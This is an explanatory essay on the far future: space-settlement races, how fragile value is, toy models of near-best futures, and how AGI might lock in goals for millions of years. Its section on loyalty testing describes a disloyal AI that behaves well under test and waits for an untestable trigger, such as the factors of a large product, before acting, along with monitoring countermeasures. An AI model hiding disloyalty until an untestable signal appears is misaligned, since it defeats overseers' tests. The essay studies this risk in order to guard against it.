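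*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later essay on the same race, argues that the race can be prevented only for a limited time. While the economy around the Sun is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, settlers with a large enough lead are beyond control. In a 1998 email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson estimated that the cost of catching them rises roughly exponentially with their lead. His correspondent Wei Dai suggested that regions might need to race only at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, though he admitted that someone would have to model it.

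The prediction rests on many assumptions, including that technology has stopped improving, that settlers differ in their goals and pass those goals on, and that the race lasts for many generations. Hanson claims only that the full set of assumptions has at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one flight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, however, probes fly straight from the Sun to their target galaxies. If such probes work, the race between galaxies has only one round, and whoever launches first with a good design wins. Selection would then have far less time to change anyone's values.

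The 1998 model also mostly leaves out slower settlers who come later and want different things. The builders in the example move at three-quarters of the racers' speed, so at any time they could have reached about 42% of the volume the racers have crossed. They might make good use of the slow-burning trunks.

### Expanding first and spending later

Assadi describes a more hopeful reply, and says the earliest version he knows of is Carl Shulman's. A group can imitate the fastest settlers until nothing is left to claim, and only then use its territory for what it values. The artists in the example lost because they used resources to make art at every stop. They could instead have sent out their seeds with an instruction to make art later.

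Such an instruction would barely handicap the artists. A seed already has to carry enough information to navigate between stars and build an industry, so one more command would add almost nothing to its weight. If it slowed the artists by one part in a trillion, then by the time the racers had travelled 10 billion light years, the artists would be a hundredth of a light year (about four light days) behind, a smaller delay than a few unlucky collisions with dust would cause.

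The reply relies on the limit to how far anyone can travel. In endless space, any handicap, however small, would eventually decide the race, but in the affectable universe the race stops before a tiny handicap has time to matter. Burning resources for speed also becomes pointless once few unclaimed galaxies remain, so the artists could stop burning them near the end. If the artists and the racers started level, each might take about half of the galaxies. On a linear view, the artists would then achieve up to half of what they could have achieved alone, less whatever they burned along the way. On a bounded view, they might lose almost nothing.

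Hanson partly agrees. In his later essay he observes that a colony can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few people behind to develop its star. Selection works against this only weakly, and those few people could fill the regions behind the frontier with life. He thinks invaders would usually use more resources taking a developed star than they could gain from it, so the first residents could stay as long as they liked. Most of the settled universe would then reflect whatever those who stayed behind happened to want. Hanson expects those wants to be somewhat arbitrary, which makes them more varied than the values of the frontier but not necessarily better.

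Shulman's argument makes it much less likely that a race would eliminate every goal except expansion, but it does not show that good goals would survive. Somebody has to put those goals into the seeds before the race begins, and the goals must then last through billions of years of copying. Assadi thinks digital error correction could preserve even complex values for that long. If defence turned out to be hard, however, the artists could never stop arming themselves and might never have time to make art.

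### Patient people and their aims

The artists' strategy requires people who will give up consumption now for benefits in the distant future, and Assadi is unsure whether people will do this. Competition might produce such people by itself, because those who save more end up owning more.

Suppose everyone earns a 5% return on their wealth. Impatient people spend part of that return, so their wealth grows by 3% a year, while patient people reinvest all of it. At the start, patient people own a tenth of all wealth, and altruists among them own a tenth of that share.

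| Years | Impatient people | Patient altruists | Other patient people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 56.8% | 4.3% | 38.9% |
| 500 | 0.06% | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The altruists' share rises tenfold, which is a reason for hope if they would otherwise have had little to bargain with. But the same process also multiplies the share of everyone else who is patient by ten, including founders of dynasties and fanatics who want to convert the galaxy. Patient people with other aims still own nine dollars for every dollar that patient altruists own.

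The race in Hanson's 1998 model selects for even more patience. Once the frontier advances steadily, settlers don't discount the future at all for investments that keep pace with the frontier. They value a landing a thousand generations from now as highly as one today. But they are this patient only about having descendants near the frontier.

Selection for patience also works against altruists who help people now. If an altruist spends her returns on treating malaria this year, her wealth grows no faster than that of someone who spends them on yachts. The altruists who gain influence are those who keep postponing their good works, and each delay looks as reasonable as the last while their rivals are still reinvesting. They can safely start spending only if the competition ends, either because nothing is left to claim or because the competitors have agreed to stop.

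## How much is lost when the goals in charge are slightly wrong

Whoever gains control of the future, whether by persuading others, bargaining with them or outgrowing them, will probably have goals that differ at least slightly from what matters. If a slight difference would remove little of the future's value, people don't need to worry much about who gains control, but if it would remove nearly all of it, a good future depends on somebody getting the goals almost exactly right.

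### A single missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, holds that value is fragile, meaning that people could lose nearly all of it by getting one thing wrong. *Complexity of value*, a short reference entry on the idea, compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. If future people kept every human value except the desire for novelty, they might work out which experience is best and replay it forever. *In Praise of Boredom* also lists sympathy and consciousness among the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) discusses another of Yudkowsky's cases, in which people stop caring about contact with reality and spend their lives in machines that simulate friendship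 and discovery. Yudkowsky sometimes goes further and suggests that almost any small change to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy the value of pursuing it.

Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that each of these examples removes a whole value. One could prove in the same way that human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But programs that learn to imitate photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. They make small errors spread over the whole face. So how much is lost when goals are slightly wrong depends on the kind of error people are likely to make.

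Suppose a good life needs both pleasure and novelty, and its value is the square root of their product. A society with a fixed budget then does best by spending half on each.

| Share of the budget spent on pleasure | Value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% |

A society loses hardly anything if it cares slightly too little about novelty, but it loses everything if it doesn't value novelty at all. Yudkowsky's examples all involve leaving a value out entirely. They show that this can be disastrous, but they are poor evidence about people who recognise the same values and weigh them differently.

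### Differences between people

The argument for fragility applies to humans as well as to machines and aliens, so Carlsmith asks how many people's goals would be disastrous by its standard. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in a machine that simulated a good life. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the universe. Writers on AI often illustrate a worthless goal with a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, and Carlsmith wonders whether most people are "paperclippers" relative to one another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would use unlimited power to fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would prefer it empty, even though the two groups think in similar ways and belong to the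 same blogging communities.

This argument ultimately implies that a person should distrust even her future self. Reading a book or falling in love will change her values a little, so she could not safely hand the universe to the person she will be next year. Carlsmith says the argument leads in this direction, but he doesn't hold the view himself. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

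One reply to the argument is that people's values would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. He is more interested in the balance of power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they get along partly because nobody has had to find out what the others would do as absolute rulers. But dividing power doesn't help if everyone who holds it wants something worthless. A universe shared between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks is hardly better than one full of paperclips, so people with good values still need enough power to protect what they care about.

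Two people can also have different values without threatening each other much. A woman who wants the universe to contain one great library can be content under almost any ruler who tolerates one. A ruler who cares slightly about what other people want might leave them a millionth of the reachable galaxies, or 20,000 galaxies. That is plenty on most views where value has an upper limit, but almost nothing if value grows in proportion to resources. The fragility of value therefore depends heavily on how value grows with resources.

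### A future that nearly everyone would like

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the most systematic argument that near-best futures are rare. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%.

These percentages come from comparing gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. So anyone who thinks mostly-great futures are rare must be willing to risk extinction for a chance at the best future, even when they could have one that sounds wonderful for certain.

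Moorhouse and MacAskill test this on a future they call "common-sense utopia". At any time a hundred billion people are alive, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise and animals suffer very little. Most people would surely choose a guarantee of this over a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but conclude that common-sense utopia could still fall far short, for reasons its inhabitants might never notice.

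A happy society could still be flawed because it is too small. On the view that value increases linearly with a society's size, one that stays in a single solar system loses almost all the value it could have had, even though its citizens would have no reason to complain.

Moral views can also disagree about how large a population should be. Suppose a society can support either a thousand lives with a wellbeing of 5 each or ten lives with a wellbeing of 100 each. For a total utilitarian, the larger population is five times better, because its total wellbeing is 5,000 rather than 1,000. On a critical-level view, the value of a life is its wellbeing minus some positive level. If that level is 10, the larger population is worth −5,000 and the smaller one 900. A society that made the wrong choice could lose everything by the standards of the correct view, even if all its members had lives worth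 living.

Digital minds raise a similar problem. If humans own them, vast numbers of them may live much worse lives than they could have. If they instead have full rights, including the vote, they may multiply until they outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that questions like these often have no answer that is acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

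They also suspect that a psychological bias makes great futures seem closer than they are. People tell themselves that life would be nearly perfect if only they had one more thing, and once they have it they find something else to want. Similarly, a society that reached common-sense utopia might discover how much it could still improve. This helps explain why our intuitions could be wrong, but it isn't much evidence that they are, since people who keep wanting more may simply be restless.

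### Value as a product

A single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future if value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to the life of someone with good friends, plenty of money and severe depression. She has only one problem, but her life may be closer to the average than to the best.

In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent. With five factors,

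V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor averages ½, so the expected value of V is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. To find how often V reaches a given level v, let s = −ln v. Minus the logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution, and adding five of these gives

P(V ≥ v) = 1 − v × (1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + s⁴/24)

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a value of v = 0.034 for a future at the 75th centile and v = 0.48 for a best feasible future, which is in the top 0.1%. So a future that is better than three-quarters of the alternatives has only about 7% of the value of a best feasible one.

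In this model, Moorhouse and MacAskill take the best feasible future from the 99.9th centile, but their own definition refers to the 99.99th, where V is 0.64. Using the 99.99th centile raises the V needed for a mostly-great future from 0.24 to 0.32 and lowers the share of futures that achieve it from 1.6% to 0.6%. They suggest 1% as a rough limit below which mostly-great futures count as a narrow target, so the choice of centile decides whether this model supports their conclusion.

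The number of factors matters too. The table uses the 99.99th centile throughout.

| Number of factors | Expected value | Best feasible future | Expected value as a share of the best | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.08% |

The model shows how a few moderate uncertainties can combine to make great outcomes rare. We can't learn from it how many factors there are, or whether value is the product of those factors.

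### How value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the toy model. They sort moral views by how the most value a civilisation could achieve depends on its resources. They call a view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures would be very rare unless people tried much harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best, and "easygoing" if it implies that such futures would be common.

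On linear views, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources and use them well. Using 80% of the galaxies at 60% of the best possible efficiency would give only 48% of the possible value, which is not enough. Since each region contributes separately to the total, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best civilisation would copy it as often as possible. It might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few other arrangements are even half as efficient, a civilisation is very unlikely to achieve a mostly-great future by accident.

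Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with evidence about experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky made a similar claim about the moments before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both writers were exaggerating. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence too, since people find it hard to compare intensities from memory. Moorhouse and MacAskill's better argument is that human brains are all very alike, so even large differences between human experiences may be small compared with the differences between all possible minds.

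**A ceiling on the value of the whole universe.** Whether a bounded view is more forgiving depends on where the ceiling applies. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe and may contain countless alien civilisations. If the ceiling applies to everything, humanity can add only a tiny amount to a huge total. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these views are linear in practice and just as fussy.

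This argument works only if humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. It fails for the curve in earlier examples, where each flourishing galaxy closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. On that curve, humanity's first ten galaxies achieve 99.9% of the difference humanity can make, however many galaxies the aliens have filled. But a hundred flourishing alien galaxies would also make everything humanity does almost worthless, which is hard to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument holds if the curve flattens more gradually.

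Someone might care only about the difference humanity makes, and think there is an upper limit to how much that difference can be worth. If the limit is low enough, a modest civilisation can get close to it. It then matters whether people limit the total good and the total bad separately, or subtract the bad from the good and limit the result.

In an invented example, each good star system closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1, and bad systems approach a floor of −1 in the same way. Common-sense utopia, which fills one system, then has a value of 0.5 and just counts as mostly great.

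| Future | Separate totals | Joint total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good systems | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 good systems and 1 bad | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Every reachable system good except 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| Every reachable system good except 10 | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| A million galaxies good and a million bad | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one common-sense utopia | 0 | 0.50 |

When good and bad are totalled separately, a civilisation gains nothing by being large once it has a few good star systems, but any harm it does still counts in full. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that has settled every reachable star and put one star system's worth of resources, about one part in 10²², to bad use. If common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the ceiling on good, that much harm is more than halfway to the floor on bad, so the civilisation as a whole is not mostly great. If bad things matter more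 than good ones, or have no floor, even less harm is enough.

Looking at the proportion of bad to good instead of the amount could avoid this, but it would mean accepting that billions of people suffering around one star hardly matter when so many people elsewhere are happy.

When good and bad are combined into a joint total, a future can contain some harm and still be mostly great. This is the only kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easygoing, but they think it has serious problems. The last two rows of the table show one of them. Adding a single pleasant solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one, even though two million galaxies of good and evil are unchanged. Very bad futures raise another problem. If value has a floor, someone whose world is already near it should accept a gamble that might add any amount of suffering, provided it also offers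 some chance of enough good to make up for the existing harm. If value has no floor, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction can start to seem preferable to taking that risk.

Caring only about humanity's own contribution is also awkward in itself, because it can lead someone to choose one option even though another gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

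These objections do not refute easygoing views, because every view on the list has some implausible consequence. A linear view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find that harder to accept than anything in the table. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that easygoing views are a small part of the range, but these views could still deserve a good deal of confidence.

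### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Someone unsure which of these views is correct can try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, each with a one-third chance of being right.

| Outcome | No limits on value | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
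| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging each row gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, so it counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, which the views themselves don't require. Multiplying one column by a million would leave that view's recommendations unchanged but make it dominate the average. Averaging therefore requires a rule for putting the columns on a common scale, which philosophers call normalisation.

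The choice of rule can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The scores below follow from their table if eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures. Each row uses a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

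| Gap that the views agree on | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| From the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| From the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| A different gap for each pair of views | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the first three rows because the answers depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. That made the best possible future over a billion times better on the unlimited view. If the value of that future has to stay at 1, the unlimited view must count for less than a billionth as much in every decision about smaller things. It would be absurd for a discovery about galaxies to have that effect.

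They prefer to compare the views two at a time. Bad things count the same on the unlimited view and the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. Good things count the same on the two views with a ceiling, so the best future should be equally good on both. These comparisons give the best future a value of 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on the other two, and the ambitious option wins by ten to one. They also take seriously an approach that gives each view the same spread of values across a fixed set of possible outcomes, which slightly favours the cautious option in their calculation.

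Under both methods, the gain from extinction to the best future counts for more on the unlimited view, which is fussy, than on any other view. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that someone who is uncertain should lean towards fussiness when all her options are better than extinction. They don't insist on this, because comparisons of value between views are very hard to justify. The ten-to-one result is also sensitive to how bad the worst future is. If the worst future were ten times as bad as the best is good on the unlimited view, the ambitious option would score about −433 under the pairwise method and the cautious one would score 17.

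### Is the target really so small?

The toy model treats the factors as independent, but the same things could influence all of them. A society that reflects carefully and listens to minorities may do better on population ethics, the rights of digital minds and the treatment of animals. Some factors can also make up for others, as close friendships can for a modest income. The next table shows two extreme cases in which each factor still averages ½.

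| How the five factors combine | Expected value as a share of the best | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and multiplied together | 5% | 0.6% |
| Perfectly correlated, and multiplied together | 17% | 13% |
| Independent, and averaged | 55% | 62% |

Correlation between the factors helps a good deal, but most futures still fall far short. Substitution matters much more, and if the factors can fully replace one another, a typical future is mostly great. Presumably they can only partly do so, because some failures seem impossible to make up for. No amount of freedom or diversity would compensate for a universe in which nobody was conscious. The factors could also work against each other, as they would if people allowed some suffering out of respect for autonomy.

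The average of ½ is also an assumption. If a richer and better-informed society could expect to score 0.9 on each of five independent factors, the expected value would be 0.59.

Extreme fragility also undermines the case for trying to improve the outcome. In the toy model, making one factor perfect doubles the expected value, however many factors there are. With five factors, the expected value rises from 3% to 6% of the greatest possible value. With a hundred, it rises from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ of that value, still practically nothing, because the other 99 factors remain unreliable. So single improvements matter most if value depends on a handful of factors, or if society is already going to get all but one right.

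People could also work on whatever makes the factors rise and fall together. If all hundred factors were perfectly correlated, the expected value would be 1/101, or about 1%, even though each factor's average would be unchanged. This favours improving how a society reaches its decisions over settling one moral question at a time.

It makes sense for someone who is unsure how future societies will behave to act as if value were robust, since her actions achieve most in that case. But if she is unsure which moral view is correct, she can't reach the same conclusion simply by comparing 6% on one view with 10⁻³⁰ on another, because she again needs a common scale.

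A future that achieves only a tiny share of a vast maximum can still be wonderful. Moorhouse accepts this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, where he worries that measuring futures against the best feasible one makes any with a small percentage sound barren. Our own world, even without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but the joy and freedom in it would still be real. The percentages measure how much better things could have been, not whether a future would be good to live in.

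Another participant in the thread asks why anyone should aim at such a narrow target if they will probably miss it. He would rather improve society's ability to find better conditions from wherever it is. The choice usually makes little practical difference, because free debate and a spread of power serve both aims. The two aims conflict over gambles such as giving one apparently wise person control of everything, which might raise the chance of a near-best future while making the more likely outcomes worse.

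### From a narrow target to an estimate

Even if only a few futures are very good, people may still reach one by aiming for it, which the toy model leaves out. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Few possible genomes produce working wings, but natural selection has produced them more than once.

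This distinction explains how MacAskill could raise his estimate of the future's expected value from under 1% to 5–10% while still thinking the target is small. The lower figure comes from his book *What We Owe The Future*. Arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it slightly after further analysis. These figures are his personal judgement.

The estimate affects what people should work on. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by the expected value if it does. Suppose these are 80% and 10%. Eliminating extinction risk would make the future 1.25 times as good in expectation, while raising the second figure to 20% would make it twice as good. Someone with an easygoing view might put the second figure at 90%, in which case preventing extinction would do more good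 than raising that figure further. These calculations leave out how hard the improvements would be to achieve.

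## Whether goals can be fixed for millions of years

A society that found good goals would gain little in the long run if it drifted away from them within a few centuries, as societies usually have until now. The Nazi regime, which Hitler called a "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could make goals last far longer. They think a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not argue that anyone is likely to do this.

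### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

On their definition, a feature of the future is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. In value lock-in, that feature is the range of values powerful actors may ever hold.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe this uncertainty as that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict the weather or the genes of future children. A historian who learns something new about the present reduces her own ignorance, but she doesn't lock anything in.

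Suppose the observer gives ten moral outlooks an equal chance of ruling the world in a million years. After a great war, she gives two of them a 49% chance each and the other eight a combined 2%. The war has caused lock-in, even if the two likely outlooks alternate in power forever and the laws change each time. A society can therefore be locked in and still change constantly. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

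Other definitions put more weight on permanence. Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a state whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because rulers might be able to change a law but never want to, especially if somebody designed them that way. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, including the Great Wall of China. The definition based on uncertainty also has a weakness, as its proponents concede, because it treats a rash decision that nobody can undo the same as the settled conclusion of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

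MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its consequences should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they change how good we should expect the future to be. Suppose a treaty permanently raises the chance of a democratic far future from 50% to 60%. The treaty removes hardly any uncertainty, so few people would call this lock-in, but it could easily meet MacAskill's conditions. An event that settled forever which of two equally good religions people followed would be lock-in, but nobody would have a reason to care which way it went. MacAskill sees no sharp line between the two ideas, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

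### Storing and copying values

A long-lived institution first needs a detailed record of its goals. Writing preserves too little. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined. With advanced AI, people could instead store a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

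The record then has to survive. Suppose the institution keeps several copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption on any given day, independently of the others. Every night, a machine compares the copies and rewrites any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two fail on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in 10¹². With five copies, three have to fail on the same day. There are ten possible trios, so the daily chance is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 1 in 10¹⁷.

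| Copies | Chance of losing the majority on a given day | Average time until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁶ | 2,700 years |
| 3 | 3 in 10¹² | 900 million years |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 270 trillion years |

Without the nightly repair, damage would build up, and most of the copies would typically be corrupt within about 2,000 years, however many there were.

In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden made a more realistic calculation for a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, over a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, which gives a single unprotected bit a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies of every bit, corrected daily, the petabyte would still contain a million or more errors by the end. With five copies, all the data would have a 99.99% chance of surviving. To guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, he added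 backups at five sites, which brings the total to 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but Finnveden points out that an institution could protect just a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. The scheme depends on a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware.

Computers make errors when they calculate as well as when they store data. To guard against these errors, an institution can repeat each part of a calculation on separate machines and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with 10³⁰ steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one with 10¹⁵.

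All these figures hold only if faults are independent. If one fault in a thousand hit every copy at once, the institution would lose its values about once in 2.7 million years, whether it kept five copies or five thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults, and they recommend storing copies far apart so that no local disaster can reach them all. But distance doesn't protect the copies from a faulty update that the institution sends to every site.

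### Applying old values to new cases

Even a perfect record of a goal can come to mean something different. Suppose an institution exists to preserve democracy, and centuries later people invent minds that can copy themselves. If every copy gets a vote, whoever makes the most copies wins. If copies get no vote, most of the population may have no say. The institution must decide what preserving democracy now requires, even though its record of the goal hasn't changed.

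Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting the original mind and asking it to judge the case. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The restarted mind has had no time to drift, but it has to learn about the modern world before it can judge, and what it learns may change its values.

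Learning and drift are hard to tell apart, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose some warning signs of drift. A better-informed mind might contradict something the institution's founders had stated plainly. A less-informed copy might hear a fair summary of the new reasoning and be sure that it broke a rule nobody wanted broken. Copies that heard the same arguments in a different order might reach different verdicts. To check for these signs, the institution could restart many copies, brief each one differently and let them debate. If they still disagreed, it could choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic and keep its machines away from whatever had caused the disagreement.

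Voting among copies removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If each of 101 judges independently misreads one case in ten, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if they all find the same bad argument convincing, even a million judges will agree on the wrong answer. For example, the judges of a society devoted to producing bliss might all accept a subtly flawed proof that some new kind of machine feels twice as much of it as any other. The society would then fill the galaxy with machines that might feel nothing, and its judges would still pass every loyalty test because they still wanted bliss.

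When a critic asked how anyone could filter out such arguments, Finnveden replied that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative". It could have most of its AI systems do narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything like philosophy. He added that this seems like a bad idea. This arrangement would keep the institution's goals stable even if they were incoherent, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice.

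An institution that did allow philosophy might not keep its founders' goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that if moral realism is true, open-minded institutions might all end up with similar goals, whatever goals they started with. In that case, only institutions that did not allow philosophy could lock in a wide variety of values. The dispute about lock-in is therefore partly about the convergence view. On that view, the societies where reflection is most likely to correct a bad goal are also the least likely to entrench one.

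### Checking that successors are loyal

Other AI systems would do most of the institution's work, so the institution would have to make sure they shared its goal. The obvious method is to simulate important situations, such as a crisis or a chance to betray the institution, and watch what each system does. A system that realised it was being tested could behave well until the test ended. But if the testers are at least as capable as the system, they can spot any clue that would reveal the test.

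Testers cannot fake some clues, however. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but as far as anyone knows, working backwards from the product to the primes is not feasible. A disloyal system could wait to act until it saw the factors of some famous product, which its testers could not produce but it could check instantly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest closely supervising systems whenever they receive an input nobody could have tested, and examining their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think an institution willing to pay for it could more likely than not develop AI that is transparent enough for this, though with significant uncertainty. They note that a team at OpenAI needed a great deal of work to understand one small part of a neural network.

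The institution could also reset its systems often, so that they had little time to drift. This is harder for jobs that require years of experience, so there the institution could use supervisors that see only the finished work and are less exposed to whatever might corrupt the worker. If it wanted more capable successors, it could improve them in small steps and have several slightly weaker systems examine every decision each new one makes.

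### Disasters and rivals

Ord has estimated the risk that natural disasters will kill everyone, or cause a collapse without recovery, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. A civilisation of machines would be much harder to destroy. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because they throw up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could wait for the dust to settle, and biological diseases would not affect them. In one or two billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so the institution would eventually have to move. Distant colonies could carry identical copies of its values, along with an agreed procedure for settling any differences.

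Human opponents are a more obvious danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Machines do all its essential work, so a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. In principle, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between roughly $300 and $15,000 per person.

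The institution might mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it and from leaving for places beyond its reach. It could let them speak freely, and even change the system by voting, while remaining stable against everything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cyberattacks, because a single flaw might disable a highly centralised world. They also say that aliens could be too strong to resist, although the best models they know of suggest that nobody will meet any for billions of years.

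They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain that machines would interpret goals correctly and stay loyal. They are most confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Their case starts from the large assumption that there is one dominant power. Finnveden agrees that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but he thinks there is a real chance that such powers would set up a joint institution, or that each would make itself stable behind strong defences.

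### How technology could end the changes it used to cause

Technology has been one of the main reasons why no regime lasts. Farming made societies more hierarchical, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. Growing knowledge gave people new options and kept destabilizing those in power. With enough knowledge, though, people could remove the causes of change one after another. The historical examples below come mostly from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, and the one about North Korea comes from Formation Research.

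| Cause of change | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Spanish invaders and their allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, or territory that nobody can conquer |
| Death of rulers | Each new leader of North Korea altered the regime | Rulers who never age, or rulers that are machines |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch coups or refuse to stop them | Machines that do the work of soldiers and police |
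| New technology | The printing press spread new religious ideas | Technological maturity |
| Natural events | Droughts, floods and epidemics | Better forecasts and stored energy |

In *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky adds chaos to the causes. Governments have never been able to track everything that happens in a country, but technology has already made them much better at it.

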